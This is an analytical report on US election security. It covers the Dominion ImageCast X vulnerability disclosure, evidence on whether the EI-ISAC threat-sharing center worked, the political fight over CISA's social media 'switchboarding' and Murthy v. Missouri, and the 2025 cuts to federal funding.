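An election office can act on a warning about a hostile internet address immediately by blocking the address. A flaw in a voting machine is harder to fix, because only the manufacturer can repair the software, and officials usually have to certify the new version before anyone can install it. To avoid tipping off attackers in the meantime, security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the manufacturer privately and publish once a fix or workaround is ready.

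The ImageCast X, from Dominion Voting Systems, is a touchscreen that prints a voter's choices on a paper ballot, both as text and as a QR code. Scanners count votes from the code, which voters cannot read. Georgia uses the machines for everyone who votes in person. Parts of 16 other states use them, mostly for the small number of voters who need an accessible machine.

In September 2020, a federal judge, Amy Totenberg, allowed experts for a group of voters suing Georgia to test an ImageCast X voting machine. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on it and found flaws throughout. The flaw Halderman (2023) considers most dangerous involves the file describing the ballot, which county workers prepare on a central computer before each election and copy to every machine with USB sticks. An attacker who altered that file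 could install vote-changing software on every ImageCast X in the county without going near the machines. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had done so, though the test machine held no data from past elections that could have shown it.

The two researchers filed their report under seal on July 1, 2021. Georgia's lawyers received it that day, but CISA and the other states with the same machines did not. In December the court told the parties to share the report with Dominion. CISA got the full report on February 2, 2022, and Dominion got an unredacted copy two days later, according to CISA's *Notice* (2022) to the court. The secrecy was meant to keep the flaws from attackers, but it kept the full details from Dominion, the only company that could fix them, for seven months.

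By February both sides in the lawsuit wanted to publish a redacted version, the voters within 30 days and Georgia even sooner. CISA asked the judge to wait, arguing that even a redacted report could help attackers if it came out before Dominion and the states had dealt with the flaws. The agency planned to publish a description of each flaw and its remedies when the process ended, but not the report itself. It could not promise a date because it did not control how fast Dominion wrote a fix or election offices installed one.

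CISA published its advisory on June 3, 2022, four months after receiving the report. *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine flaws and urges officials to reduce the risks "as soon as possible". In the meantime, CISA told offices to lock up the machines, use tamper-evident seals, keep the equipment off the internet and check the printed text on ballots in audits after each election. California's secretary of state sent the advisory to county officials the same day.

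The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting equipment, had learned of the draft only a week earlier. In *EAC Issues Advisory on Dominion ImageCast X Component* (2022), it said it would not withdraw the machine's certification because it had concluded that none of the flaws violated the standards used to certify it. It offered to speed up its review of a patch. Dominion's new version entered testing in October 2022, and the commission certified it on March 16, 2023.

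Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, then announced that the state would not install the software until after the 2024 presidential election. His office's practical reasons were that workers would have to update and test about 40,000 machines by hand and that the state was still trying the software in five counties, according to State Affairs' *Election officials tout Georgia's secure voting system, but some eyebrows are raised*. He also called the risks "theoretical and imaginary" in *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023).

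Raffensperger relied on MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that Dominion had hired to review the findings. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) judged the attacks "operationally infeasible". It found that five of the six would affect only one machine at a time and that audits could detect altered QR codes. But MITRE's staff did not test a machine, and they assumed that officials strictly controlled access to Dominion's equipment and software. That was already untrue in Georgia, where local officials in Coffee County had let outsiders copy the state's election software in early 2021. Halderman also pointed out that Georgia's audits were too limited to be a reliable safeguard. MITRE was probably right that an attack would be harder in a polling place than in a laboratory, but that was a weak reason to leave known flaws in place.

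The argument for keeping the report secret had weakened once a certified patch was available. A group of security experts argued in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (Freedom to Tinker, May 2023) that hiding details after a manufacturer has had time to fix a flaw makes users less safe. Halderman thought CISA's advisory gave officials too little detail to see why the fixes were urgent. Totenberg had sealed both his report and MITRE's because she feared hackers could use them, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. She released them in June 2023, with a few technical details removed from Halderman's. By then Georgia, Dominion and CISA supported publication.

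The experts' argument works best when users can install a patch themselves. Voters cannot update a voting machine, and Georgia had already said it would leave the flaws in place for another 18 months. Publication put pressure on the state but also gave attackers more information, and the pressure was not enough to get the update installed. Raffensperger's office later proposed spending $15 million on it. Legislators did not provide the money, as Amy (2026) reports in *Georgia was going to dump voting machines that Trump hates*, and have put off choosing a new voting system until 2028.

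By August 2026 Georgia still had not installed the update, and a Princeton researcher, Max Springer, had exploited a different weakness in the same voting system. Officials had known since 2022 that someone might be able to use public records to match voters to their ballots, but had mostly dismissed the method as too complicated. Springer used AI to search the records and worked out, with fair certainty, how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted in the May primaries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weaknesses in system* (2026). He said that AI had made such attacks possible for people without programming skills. The secretary of state's office told counties to take down some of the data he had used.

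## How strong is the evidence that the center worked?

By the end of 2024, the EI-ISAC had thousands of members, and most of the officials who described their dealings with it were pleased. There is much less evidence that it stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Three weeks after the presidential election, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which ran the EI-ISAC, said in a press release, *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024), that no threat had succeeded. CIS gave much of the credit to Albert sensors, malicious-domain blocking, and the EI-ISAC's exercises and information sharing.

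### Election Day 2024

More than 1,000 people used the EI-ISAC's online situation room on Election Day (about 1,300, according to the press release). Five weeks later, the Center for Internet Security wrote that it had received no reports of a successful compromise of election infrastructure. According to Government Technology, CISA director Jen Easterly said there was no evidence of malicious activity with "a material impact" on the security or integrity of that infrastructure.

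Neither statement rules out an unnoticed break-in, and Easterly's also allows for one that did little damage. Attacks can take a long time to surface. More than a year after the 2016 election, officials in State 2 were still telling Senate staff that nobody had ever attacked their systems. Election offices had far more monitoring in 2024, so the lack of reports was stronger evidence that no break-in had happened than it would have been in 2016. But Albert sensors miss some kinds of attack, and many local offices had no sensor.

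Even if there were no break-ins, that wouldn't show that the center prevented them. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that anyone changed a vote in 2016, before the EI-ISAC existed. Attackers may fail because the defenses are good, but they may also not try very hard, or prefer another method. In 2024, for example, somebody used bomb hoaxes. The FBI said that many of them appeared to come from Russian email domains, though CIS still did not know in December who had sent them.

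CIS's percentages for the day also rest on a small number of reports. Members made roughly 50, so the 14 percent that concerned threats comes to about seven reports, and the 6 percent that concerned phishing to about three. A few more reports would have changed the percentages noticeably. The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. Members directly reported five bomb threats, while the national total, which includes batches that state offices passed on, was more than 100.

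The most impressive figure in the press release is the 138,782 attempted connections to harmful websites that CIS's domain-blocking service stopped. Nearly 60,000 were to sites known to spread malicious software, and more than 21,000 were to phishing sites. But a computer can add to the total each time it retries a blocked site, and CIS did not say how many computers or offices were involved. Nearly 30,000 of the attempts were to command-and-control sites, which attackers use to send instructions to machines they have already infected. Blocking those connections can contain an infection, but the attempts may also mean that some machines were infected.

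### Members and messages

The center grew quickly after it opened in February 2018. It had signed up 849 local jurisdictions when DHS's Office of Inspector General (OIG) first audited the department's election work that year, and more than 2,300 when OIG did so again in 2020. Albert sensors covered election systems in 35 states in July 2018 and 45 by that November.

Most local election offices had not joined the center, though the exact share depends on how offices are counted. GAO used a total of about 10,300 local jurisdictions, of which 2,267, or 22 percent, were members in November 2019. CISA gave the inspector general a total of 7,997 in September 2020, which would put membership at about 29 percent. The offices that had not joined were probably mostly small, since a clerk without IT staff has less use for technical warnings and less time to read them. Large counties hold a disproportionate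 share of voters, so the center's members served more of the electorate than these percentages suggest. This broader coverage is less reassuring if an attacker only wants to embarrass one poorly defended office.

Message counts are harder to interpret. By September 2019 the EI-ISAC had sent members 263 "alerts", but that total included weekly emails and explanations of security terms. A more useful measure would be how many of the 3,389 notices based on Albert data in 2018 led an office to remove an intruder or fix a flaw, and how long that took.

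### What election officials thought

State officials interviewed by GAO praised the EI-ISAC's emails, and those from five of the eight states praised its Election Day chat rooms. Officials from one state said they had learned in the chat rooms, in real time, about problems elsewhere and possible solutions.

GAO also interviewed officials from three local jurisdictions that were members of the center. Officials from two found the center's emails valuable, and one of these jurisdictions used the information to improve its plans for operating during an emergency. Officials from the third said the emails were too general for their circumstances. GAO picked the largest jurisdiction in each of three states, so it did not hear from small offices, which are the majority nationwide. It also asked different officials different questions, so its tallies are a rough guide at best.

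For its second audit, *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems, but Work Remains* (2020), the DHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 11 officials from the associations of secretaries of state and state election directors. Ten said DHS was doing more outreach, and nine described a positive working relationship. Nobody disagreed, and the auditors recorded the remaining answers as not applicable.

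CISA's field staff were more critical. The auditors interviewed 37 of them. Eight said the threat information that CISA and DHS's intelligence office gave election officials was too highly classified, eight said the briefings did not suit the officials' needs, and seven said the information was available from public sources. These employees had little reason to criticize their own agency, so their complaints deserve some weight. However, they were describing federal briefings, not the EI-ISAC's plainer emails.

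Surveys reached many more local officials but asked less about the center. For the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), researchers emailed 11,678 local officials in February and March 2024, and 928 responded, or about 8 percent. Brennan Center (2026) gives the sample as 735, the number used in the survey's revised charts. The researchers weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but that would not correct the results if officials who care about security were more likely to reply.

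To increase election security since 2020, 54 percent of respondents said their offices had introduced or improved cybersecurity protections, such as individual logins, and 36 percent said they had taken part in or led security training. The published results contain no question about the EI-ISAC, so they cannot show whether its members did more than other offices.

The closest thing to a national assessment of the service is a survey from the following spring, after the federal government had begun to cut it. Of 858 local officials, 80 percent said CISA should give them at least as much support as it had in 2024, according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025). Sixty-one percent were worried about the cuts to CISA (Brennan Center, 2025). The question about support covered CISA as a whole, and people seldom ask for less free help. Still, 80 percent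 are unlikely to have answered this way if they had found the help useless or intrusive.

### What the auditors found

Federal auditors looked mostly at CISA, which paid for the EI-ISAC and decided what services it had to offer, and much less at CIS. Their three main complaints were about planning, staffing and speed.

The DHS inspector general reported in *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019) that in May 2018, six months before the midterm elections, the agency that later became CISA had only 11 people working full-time on election security. Most were contractors or on loan from other parts of the agency. One physical security adviser was responsible for six states. DHS's plan for protecting elections had no milestones for judging progress. State officials and DHS's partners also told the auditors that the department could take more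 than two weeks to declassify the technical details of an attack, by which time the details were of little use.

GAO found in February 2020 that CISA had not finished its plans for that year's elections, although the presidential primaries were starting that month. CISA had also not documented how it would fix problems identified in two reviews of its 2018 work, one of them by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Its field staff could do little at short notice on Election Day, and it was unclear what CISA would do if an attack exhausted a state's own resources. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a network meant to help in emergencies. CISA completed the plans by March and dealt with most of the problems RAND had raised, and GAO later closed all three of its recommendations.

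The inspector general's most concrete finding in 2020 was that CISA delivered services slowly. Of 79 cybersecurity assessments with usable records, CISA had completed 42 too late to meet the requesters' needs. In October 2017, one secretary of state requested a test of how staff would respond to phishing emails. CISA finished it in January 2019, after the midterms. By May 2020 CISA had 132 security advisers, up from 102 at the first audit, but 27 of the 37 field staff the auditors interviewed said the agency needed more cybersecurity advisers.

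The inspector general also warned that CISA's election plans focused on hacking and paid too little attention to violence and other physical threats. CISA officials replied that intelligence about physical threats was rare. Three years later, envelopes containing fentanyl arrived at election offices, and the bomb hoaxes followed in 2024. By then the EI-ISAC and CISA were paying much more attention to physical threats, so either the warning or events had changed their priorities.

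The audit did not go as far as its title, which states that DHS "has secured" the nation's election systems. The inspector general set out to evaluate how well DHS coordinated with the states. Because of the pandemic, the auditors could not get a classified briefing on current threats to elections. They also found that CISA had not established effective measures of its performance. Its targets included how much outreach it did and how many products it delivered within 60 days of a request. It could meet both without making any election office safer.

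### The missing comparison

Judging whether the EI-ISAC prevented break-ins requires knowing what would have happened without it. Comparing states doesn't help because all 50 joined within the first year. Local members could in principle be compared with non-members, but no published study appears to have done this, and the results could mislead in either direction. Offices with IT staff were probably more likely to join and also harder to hack, which would make the center look more effective than it was. Members with sensors would also detect attacks that other offices missed, so membership could appear to increase the risk of attack. Warnings also reached non-members through state officials and the press, so some of them benefited too.

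The small number of known break-ins also makes the center's effect hard to measure. Suppose that one in every 1,000 local offices suffers a serious breach at each election, and that 2,500 offices are members. Members would suffer an average of 2.5 breaches per election if membership made no difference, and 1.25 if it halved the risk. But even if membership made no difference, members would suffer one breach or none in more than a quarter of elections by luck alone. It would take many elections to tell the two cases apart, and attackers would change their methods in the meantime. Attackers who find a well-defended system and give up may also leave nothing to count.

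Comparing elections before and after 2018 does not isolate the center's effect either, because states were improving many other defenses at the same time. The Center for Election Innovation & Research has surveyed states since 2018, and its *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report* (2025) uses the latest answers from 40 of them. Of these, 39 said they back up their voter databases, 37 audit them for weaknesses, 36 monitor their networks, and 34 require more than a password to log in. Among the states that answered in 2024, 16 of 23 used Albert sensors and 21 of 24 used at least one federal service. Because most states had most of these protections, nobody can tell which one made the difference. Norden, who supports the EI-ISAC, also credits paper ballots and better-protected networks for the improvement in election security.

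The one comparison in the inspector general's 2019 report is between election systems and computer systems in other critical infrastructure sectors, not between members and non-members. A DHS technical team had assessed both and saw "no clear difference" in how vulnerable they were. The team could judge only organizations that had asked for an assessment, and the comparison came too early to show any effect of the EI-ISAC. A better test might have used the weekly scans for known flaws that DHS was already running on 141 election networks. DHS could have recorded how quickly each office fixed the flaws, and compared offices that had just joined the center with similar ones that joined a year later. Known flaws are much more common than break-ins, so a difference would have shown up sooner. CISA later created metrics for how some of its technical services affected election offices' cyber risks.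 GAO noted this when it closed its recommendation but gave no results.

Information sharing in other sectors has the same gap. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) reviewed how 14 federal agencies exchanged warnings about cyber threats with the owners of critical infrastructure, and consulted seven organizations outside the federal government. All 14 agencies acknowledged that they had not fully solved long-standing problems. One outside organization said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. The White House had a plan with eight initiatives to improve sharing, but GAO found that it had no measures of whether they produced results. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the plan, agreed with this finding but rejected GAO's recommendation to fix it. By December 2024 the office was working on such measures, but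 GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

Without independent research, most of the figures on the EI-ISAC's performance come from CIS, which depended on federal grants to run it and had an obvious interest in showing success. Members' reports were confidential, so outsiders could not check CIS's conclusions against the evidence. Its counts are therefore more trustworthy than its explanations of them. None of this suggests that CIS made anything up, and an organization trying to exaggerate would probably not have disclosed that it received only about 50 reports on the busiest day of its four-year cycle.

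### A night's warning

Supporters can reasonably reply that people install smoke alarms without first running a controlled trial. Passing on a hostile internet address takes very little effort, and an office that blocks the address is safe from attacks from it. CIS says this worked on Election Day 2024, when members blocked addresses that others had reported for scanning or for guessing passwords.

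In the most direct public claim that one member's report protected another, CIS did not name the offices that sent or used the reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same attackers would have tried to break into the other offices, or whether they would have succeeded. Attackers can also switch to a new address fairly easily, so blocking one may protect an office only briefly.

The best-documented case is the white powder mailings of September 2024, when Connecticut's election staff received an alert the day before they learned of an envelope addressed to them. It is an imperfect example because the alert came from CISA rather than the EI-ISAC, and because the envelope never reached the office, so the staff did not have to use their preparations.

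The bomb hoaxes that November are better evidence than the absence of hacking, because these attacks did take place. John Cohen of CIS said that in almost every case voting continued or stopped only briefly, and he credited months of joint preparation by police and election officials. Cohen was describing his own organization's work, and polling places might have coped without it.

The network most clearly improved the speed of warnings. Many states had waited about a year for official word of the 2016 Russian hacking, but Connecticut apparently heard about the envelopes the day they arrived elsewhere.

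## Why did election threat-sharing become a political target?

Most of the political attacks on the network were about its role in reporting social media posts, rather than its work against hacking. In 2020 election officials also used it to report posts they considered false, and CIS and CISA passed their reports to the companies that could delete the posts, a practice CISA called switchboarding. Many Republicans in Congress considered this censorship, and it damaged their opinion of everything else CISA did for elections.

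### From phishing to false claims

Russia's 2016 campaign included propaganda as well as hacking. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, used social media to weaken Americans' confidence in their democracy. In March 2018 DHS set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force, which later became part of CISA, according to *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a highly critical report from the Senate Commerce Committee under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz.

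A local election clerk who found a post giving the wrong voting instructions had no obvious person to call at Facebook or Twitter. CIS already took clerks' calls about hacking at all hours. By the 2020 election, the EI-ISAC was the "singular conduit" through which officials reported false claims to the companies, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021). The Partnership was a group of research organizations that worked with CIS on these reports.

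Some of the reports were of a kind that any security network would share. In one case, someone posing as the Election Assistance Commission emailed Arizona voters a link to a fake voting website that asked for their Social Security and driver's license numbers. The email spread false information about an election, but it was also ordinary phishing. Other reports concerned accounts that posed as election offices. A post claiming that a county was throwing away ballots was harder to classify. It might be a lie, a misunderstanding or an exaggerated account of a real event, and it was usually political speech.

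The task force's name suggested a focus on foreign threats, but election clerks want rumors about their polling places corrected wherever they start. Brian Scully, who led the task force, testified that CISA forwarded reports without checking whether the posts came from abroad. Nearly all of the posts were probably American. Fewer than 1 percent of the Partnership's cases involved any sign of foreign interference.

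### Switchboarding in 2020

An official who found a false post could send it to CIS. CIS reported it to CISA and the social media company, and shared it with the Partnership, whose researchers looked for similar posts elsewhere. CISA's task force also forwarded reports to the companies. Each company then checked the post against its own rules and decided whether to delete it, label it or leave it up. The routes overlapped, and Scully recalled that one company had complained about duplicate reports.

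Some officials skipped CIS and wrote straight to CISA. In one exchange published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a Maryland election official emailed Scully a few tweets about mail-in ballots. Scully forwarded the email to Twitter, which replied immediately that it would escalate the matter and later confirmed it had acted on the tweets for violating its policies.

Four Stanford students interning at CISA came up with the idea for the Partnership when they saw that local officials had nobody to assess false claims for them. After consulting CISA, four organizations formed it on July 26, 2020, 100 days before the election: the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics company Graphika, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. At its busiest it had 120 analysts, many of them students.

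Each case became a "ticket" in a shared database. One analyst archived the post and looked for a published fact-check, a more senior analyst traced its origin and spread, and a manager decided how to respond. On October 13, for example, a civic group reported a post that people were copying all over Facebook. Its advice about marks on ballots was well-meant but did not apply in every state. The analysts alerted Facebook and Twitter, and told CIS so that it could inform election officials.

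Analysts also sent claims they had found to CIS, so that the relevant election official could confirm or refute them. The official's answer helped the analysts judge whether a post broke a platform's rules. This was a sensible way to check a rumor, but it meant officials could help decide whether an accusation against their own office was false.

The Election Integrity Partnership logged 639 relevant tickets between September 3 and November 19, 2020. Its own analysts created 79 percent of them. CIS supplied 101, or 16 percent, mostly from election officials. CIS's tickets included half the tickets about fake official accounts and four of the nine about phishing, so they were closer to the network's original purpose than most of the Partnership's work. Seventy-two percent of all 639 tickets concerned claims that cast doubt on the election results without good evidence.

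To check what the companies had done, the researchers ran a program on December 7 that visited all 4,832 links in the tickets. The companies had labeled 21 percent of the posts and put another 1 percent behind a click-through warning. A further 13 percent were gone, though the people who posted them may have deleted some. The remaining 65 percent showed no sign of any action, but the program could not detect whether a company had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

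These figures cover everything in the Partnership's tickets, not just the reports from election officials. CISA kept its own record of the reports it forwarded but has not shared it with the Senate Commerce Committee, so it is unclear how many there were or how often the companies acted on them.

### The case against CISA

In June 2023 staff of the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of CISA*, accusing the agency of colluding with technology companies and disinformation researchers to censor Americans. According to The Daily Wire's *Biden Administration Colluded With Big Tech To Censor Americans*, they wrote that a free society was impossible under a government that acts as "the ultimate arbiter of truth in political ...". Missouri, Louisiana and several people whose posts the companies had restricted were already making a similar argument in court.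 Their lawsuit, *Missouri v. Biden*, produced much of the evidence that both congressional committees used, including Scully's testimony.

The critics begin with the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. The government therefore could not have ordered Twitter to delete most of the posts that election officials disliked. The plaintiffs argued that it could not get the same result by pressuring the company privately. A company can ignore an ordinary user's complaint, but it has reasons to keep the government happy. Since 2018, CISA had been organizing regular meetings with the companies, which Justice Department and FBI officials attended. Scully acknowledged that CISA forwarded posts knowing the companies would apply their rules to them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he also conceded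 that the companies would not have acted on posts that nobody had flagged to them.

The second objection is that Congress never gave CISA this job. Jeh Johnson's 2017 designation covered buildings, machines and databases. A false post may change someone's vote, but it does not disable them. CISA's authority over cybersecurity does not obviously cover false posts either, because the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in 2021 that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", a view that would let the agency concern itself with almost anything people believe. Her statement was alarming to anyone who had worried in 2017 that the designation had no clear limits.

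In January 2024 Senate staff asked DHS which law authorized its work on misinformation. DHS replied four months later without citing any provision. The Partnership's researchers had written that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, which cites the House report, the associations of secretaries of state and state election directors recommended that CISA leave this work because so much of it was domestic. If so, some of the officials switchboarding was meant to help also had doubts about it.

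The critics also accuse the people making these judgments of political bias. The Partnership identified right-leaning influencers, partisan news outlets, and President Trump and his family as leading repeat spreaders of false claims about the election. That may reflect who was making such claims in 2020, but many of the cases required judgment as well as fact-checking. Nearly half of the tickets involved an issue that the analysts considered exaggerated, and 17 percent involved claims that nobody could verify. For 58 percent, the analysts found no published fact-check. Democrats and Republicans will often disagree about whether someone has exaggerated a real incident. The Senate committee adds that some members of a panel advising CISA on misinformation had publicly expressed left-wing views.

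CISA stopped switchboarding in 2022, but the work continued elsewhere. Scully said the agency stopped because the work took too much staff time, not because it had legal doubts. In July 2022, Kim Wyman, then CISA's senior election adviser, said the agency was "currently transferring this work" to the information-sharing centers, according to an August 2023 letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2023) to Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. CIS forwarded reports during that year's midterm elections. It received $38.1 million from the federal government in 2022, mainly from DHS, and the critics saw a government agency paying a nonprofit to do what the agency should not do itself. This charge was the most dangerous one for the EI-ISAC because it treated the center's independence from the government as evidence against it.

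Mayorkas had testified that CISA engaged in switchboarding in 2018 and 2020 but no longer did so. The House Judiciary Committee disputed that the practice had ended, citing messages from February 2021 in which CISA officials flagged alleged disinformation to Facebook at the request of "an elections stakeholder".

### What CISA and the researchers answered

The Daily Wire reported that CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, denied the House report's findings. Scully testified that the companies made their own decisions under their policies. The Partnership's figures partly support him, because the companies acted on about a third of the posts and would probably have acted on more if they had felt obliged to obey.

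The critics also overstated the number of requests. The Senate Commerce Committee describes more than 600 tickets as requests to remove content. But the Election Integrity Partnership shared only 363 of its tickets with any outside organization, and some of those were for information only. It shared 220 with Twitter and 158 with Facebook, and some went to both. Its policy was to alert a company only when a post appeared to break that company's published rules.

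The low removal rate does not rule out pressure, since a company might refuse most requests and still give in on a few because of who was asking. The rules were also not entirely the companies' own idea. In August 2020 the Partnership published a comparison of their election policies, and several companies then tightened theirs. The Partnership counted this among its achievements, while the Senate committee regards it as pressure. The researchers were private citizens with the right to lobby a company, but their close contact with CISA makes it harder to separate their influence from the government's.

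The same problem affects arguments about who created the Partnership. Fox News' *Secret reports reveal how government worked to censor Americans* describes a second House report, from November 2023, which argued that DHS officials had helped set up the Partnership. The Partnership had already published most of the basic facts, including the students' internships and the meeting where they presented the idea to CISA. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this was consultation or control.

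CISA's defenders also point out that officials of both parties sent in reports. CIS's tickets were especially likely to concern Washington, Connecticut and Ohio. Connecticut's chief election official in 2020 was Denise Merrill, the Democrat who had led the opposition to the designation, but Washington's, Kim Wyman, who later joined CISA, and Ohio's were Republicans. In its report's subtitle, the Senate committee blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into "the Thought Police", but the CISA switchboarding it documents in most detail took place in 2020, when Trump was president.

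This is a good answer to the claim that Democrats designed the system to help their own party. It is a weaker answer to the First Amendment objection, because officials of both parties have the same interest in removing criticism of their offices. An even harder objection to answer is that DHS never identified a law that let it pass on complaints about Americans' opinions of an election, although CISA could reasonably treat a fake election website as a security threat.

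### Murthy v. Missouri

The plaintiffs won at first. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in Louisiana barred several agencies, including CISA, from pressing companies to remove protected speech while the case went on. An appeals court narrowed the order that September and removed CISA from it, but added CISA again in October.

The Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three on June 26, 2024, in the case by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority decided it on standing, the rule that people who sue must show that the defendant caused them an injury that a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, they had to show that a federal agency would probably cause a company to restrict their posts again soon. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not shown this. The companies had their own reasons to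 moderate posts and had started before much of the government contact, so the plaintiffs could not reliably trace particular restrictions to particular officials.

The plaintiffs could seldom tell from a company's decision to delete a post what the company would have done without the government's involvement. Anyone trying to show that the EI-ISAC prevented break-ins faces the same difficulty.

The Court did not decide whether the agencies had violated the First Amendment, though three justices would have decided it. In passages that the Louisiana Attorney General quotes, they described a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials and called it "blatantly unconstitutional". They were writing about COVID-19 posts, however, so their opinion offers little guidance on whether a county clerk could report a false polling date through CISA.

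The case went back to Doughty's court. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order accusing the Biden administration of coercing social media companies. That left the Justice Department defending agencies whose earlier conduct the president had condemned. In March 2026 it settled with the plaintiffs, and Doughty approved the settlement as a consent decree, which a court can enforce.

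The decree bars CISA, the surgeon general and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' decisions about posts. The decree covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. The article also says the decree lasts ten years, though the encyclopedia calls it permanent.

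Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the suit when he was Missouri's attorney general. *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), an announcement from his Senate office, says the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. But the parties settled before any court had made a final ruling on that question, and by then both sides had political reasons to settle. The terms are also milder than the announcement suggests. Agencies may still give companies information to use as the companies wish, and may say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they do not threaten anyone. CISA could probably forward a clerk's complaint today without violating the decree if it left the decision to the company.

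### Sensors and voter rolls

Two other disputes suggest that avoiding social media would not have protected the network from politics. The first was over CIS's Albert network sensors, which several rural counties in Washington State, including Ferry and Lincoln, had decided to remove by 2022. Some local Republicans distrusted the 2020 election results and suspected that the devices gave outsiders a way into county systems.

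Albert sends data about a county's network to CIS, a nonprofit in another state, and few county commissioners can check for themselves what happens to it. The system has nothing to do with what people post online, and it cannot change a vote or a voter record. But CIS's close ties to CISA made its assurances less persuasive to people who already distrusted the agency. The counties' decisions left them with less warning of an attack, though they also showed that participation was voluntary, as DHS had promised.

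The second dispute concerned the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), which seven states founded in 2012 with help from the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its members compare their voter rolls and driver's license records to find people who have moved, died or registered in two states. ERIC is not part of the federal government. Its member states fund it and each has a seat on its governing board, so they have more control over it than they ever had over the EI-ISAC.

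Republican officials still took nine states out of ERIC in 2022 and 2023. Louisiana suspended its membership in January 2022, soon after a right-wing website, The Gateway Pundit, portrayed ERIC as a left-wing project. The site's founder, Jim Hoft, was also a plaintiff in *Missouri v. Biden*. Alabama followed a year later, and then Florida, Missouri and West Virginia left together in March 2023. Trump urged all Republican governors to do the same. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, had praised ERIC as a tool against fraud only weeks before he withdrew. Iowa, Virginia and Texas also left.

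Some of the complaints were about choices ERIC had actually made. It required members to write to eligible people who were not registered to vote, which some Republicans thought helped Democrats. It also gave a non-voting board seat to David Becker, one of its founders, whom critics considered partisan. In March 2023 the members removed the non-voting seats but could not agree on making the letters optional. State control let dissatisfied states negotiate, and when that failed, they could easily leave.

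A nonprofit host therefore did not protect the sensors, and state control did not stop members from leaving ERIC. Both arrangements address the fear of a federal takeover, which was the main objection in 2017, but by 2022 many critics distrusted the people running elections at every level of government. State control did help ERIC survive. About two dozen states stayed, and because members funded it, no single official in Washington could cut off its money. But an information-sharing center becomes less useful to everyone when members leave, even if their reasons are bad. ERIC's remaining states, for example, can no longer easily spot a voter who has moved to Florida or Texas.

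### From Krebs to the 2025 review

CISA first lost the president's support when its director, Chris Krebs, publicly defended a statement that the 2020 election was secure. Before the election, the agency had set up a web page, Rumor Control, to answer false claims about voting. On November 12, with Trump refusing to accept defeat, leaders of the state and federal coordinating council and its industry counterpart jointly called the election "the most secure in American history" and said there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes. CISA published their statement.

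Trump fired Krebs by tweet five days later, calling the statement "highly inaccurate". In it, Krebs had told the public that a claim was wrong, without asking a company to delete anything. Even the 2026 decree allows officials to do that. The council's state and local majority did not protect him, although its leaders had also signed the statement. Early in his second term, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs, which Votebeat describes as apparent retribution.

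By then CISA had largely given up the work that had angered Congress, but too late to satisfy the new administration. CISA (2025) described its response to Trump's order on censorship in a March 4, 2025, letter to Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees elections. It had completed a first review of its election work, with "a particular focus" on misinformation, and said it was taking action against employees who had taken part in that work. It had also begun a wider review of all its election services, funding and jobs to check that they fit its legal authority and core mission, and had paused its election security activities in the meantime.

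CISA gave a different reason for ending federal funding for the EI-ISAC, saying that the work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". In the letter, CISA did not argue that the center's warnings about hackers were inaccurate, ineffective or illegal. Nor did it accuse the center of censorship, although CIS's part in switchboarding was well known by then. An agency can change its priorities without showing that a program has failed, so CIS had no specific charge to answer.

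The critics had a reasonable case that CISA should stop forwarding complaints about Americans' posts, but that was little reason to suspend help with phishing or flawed voting machines. CISA told state officials much the same thing it had told Morelle, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025). A spokesperson later said that under Biden the agency had exceeded its legal authority, including by "electioneering and censorship". CISA said it did not plan to publish the wider review, so the states could not see which services it had judged unlawful.

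## What happened after federal support was withdrawn?

At the start of 2025, DHS was paying CIS $48.5 million a year, mostly to run the MS-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration withdrew about $1 million of this in February, which ended federal support for the EI-ISAC, and another $10 million in March. The Record's *CISA cuts $10 million annually from ISAC funding for states* reported that CISA described the cuts slightly differently, as a single reduction of $10 million a year to the two centers. CISA said the centers' threat analysis, incident response and outreach duplicated services it already offered the states.

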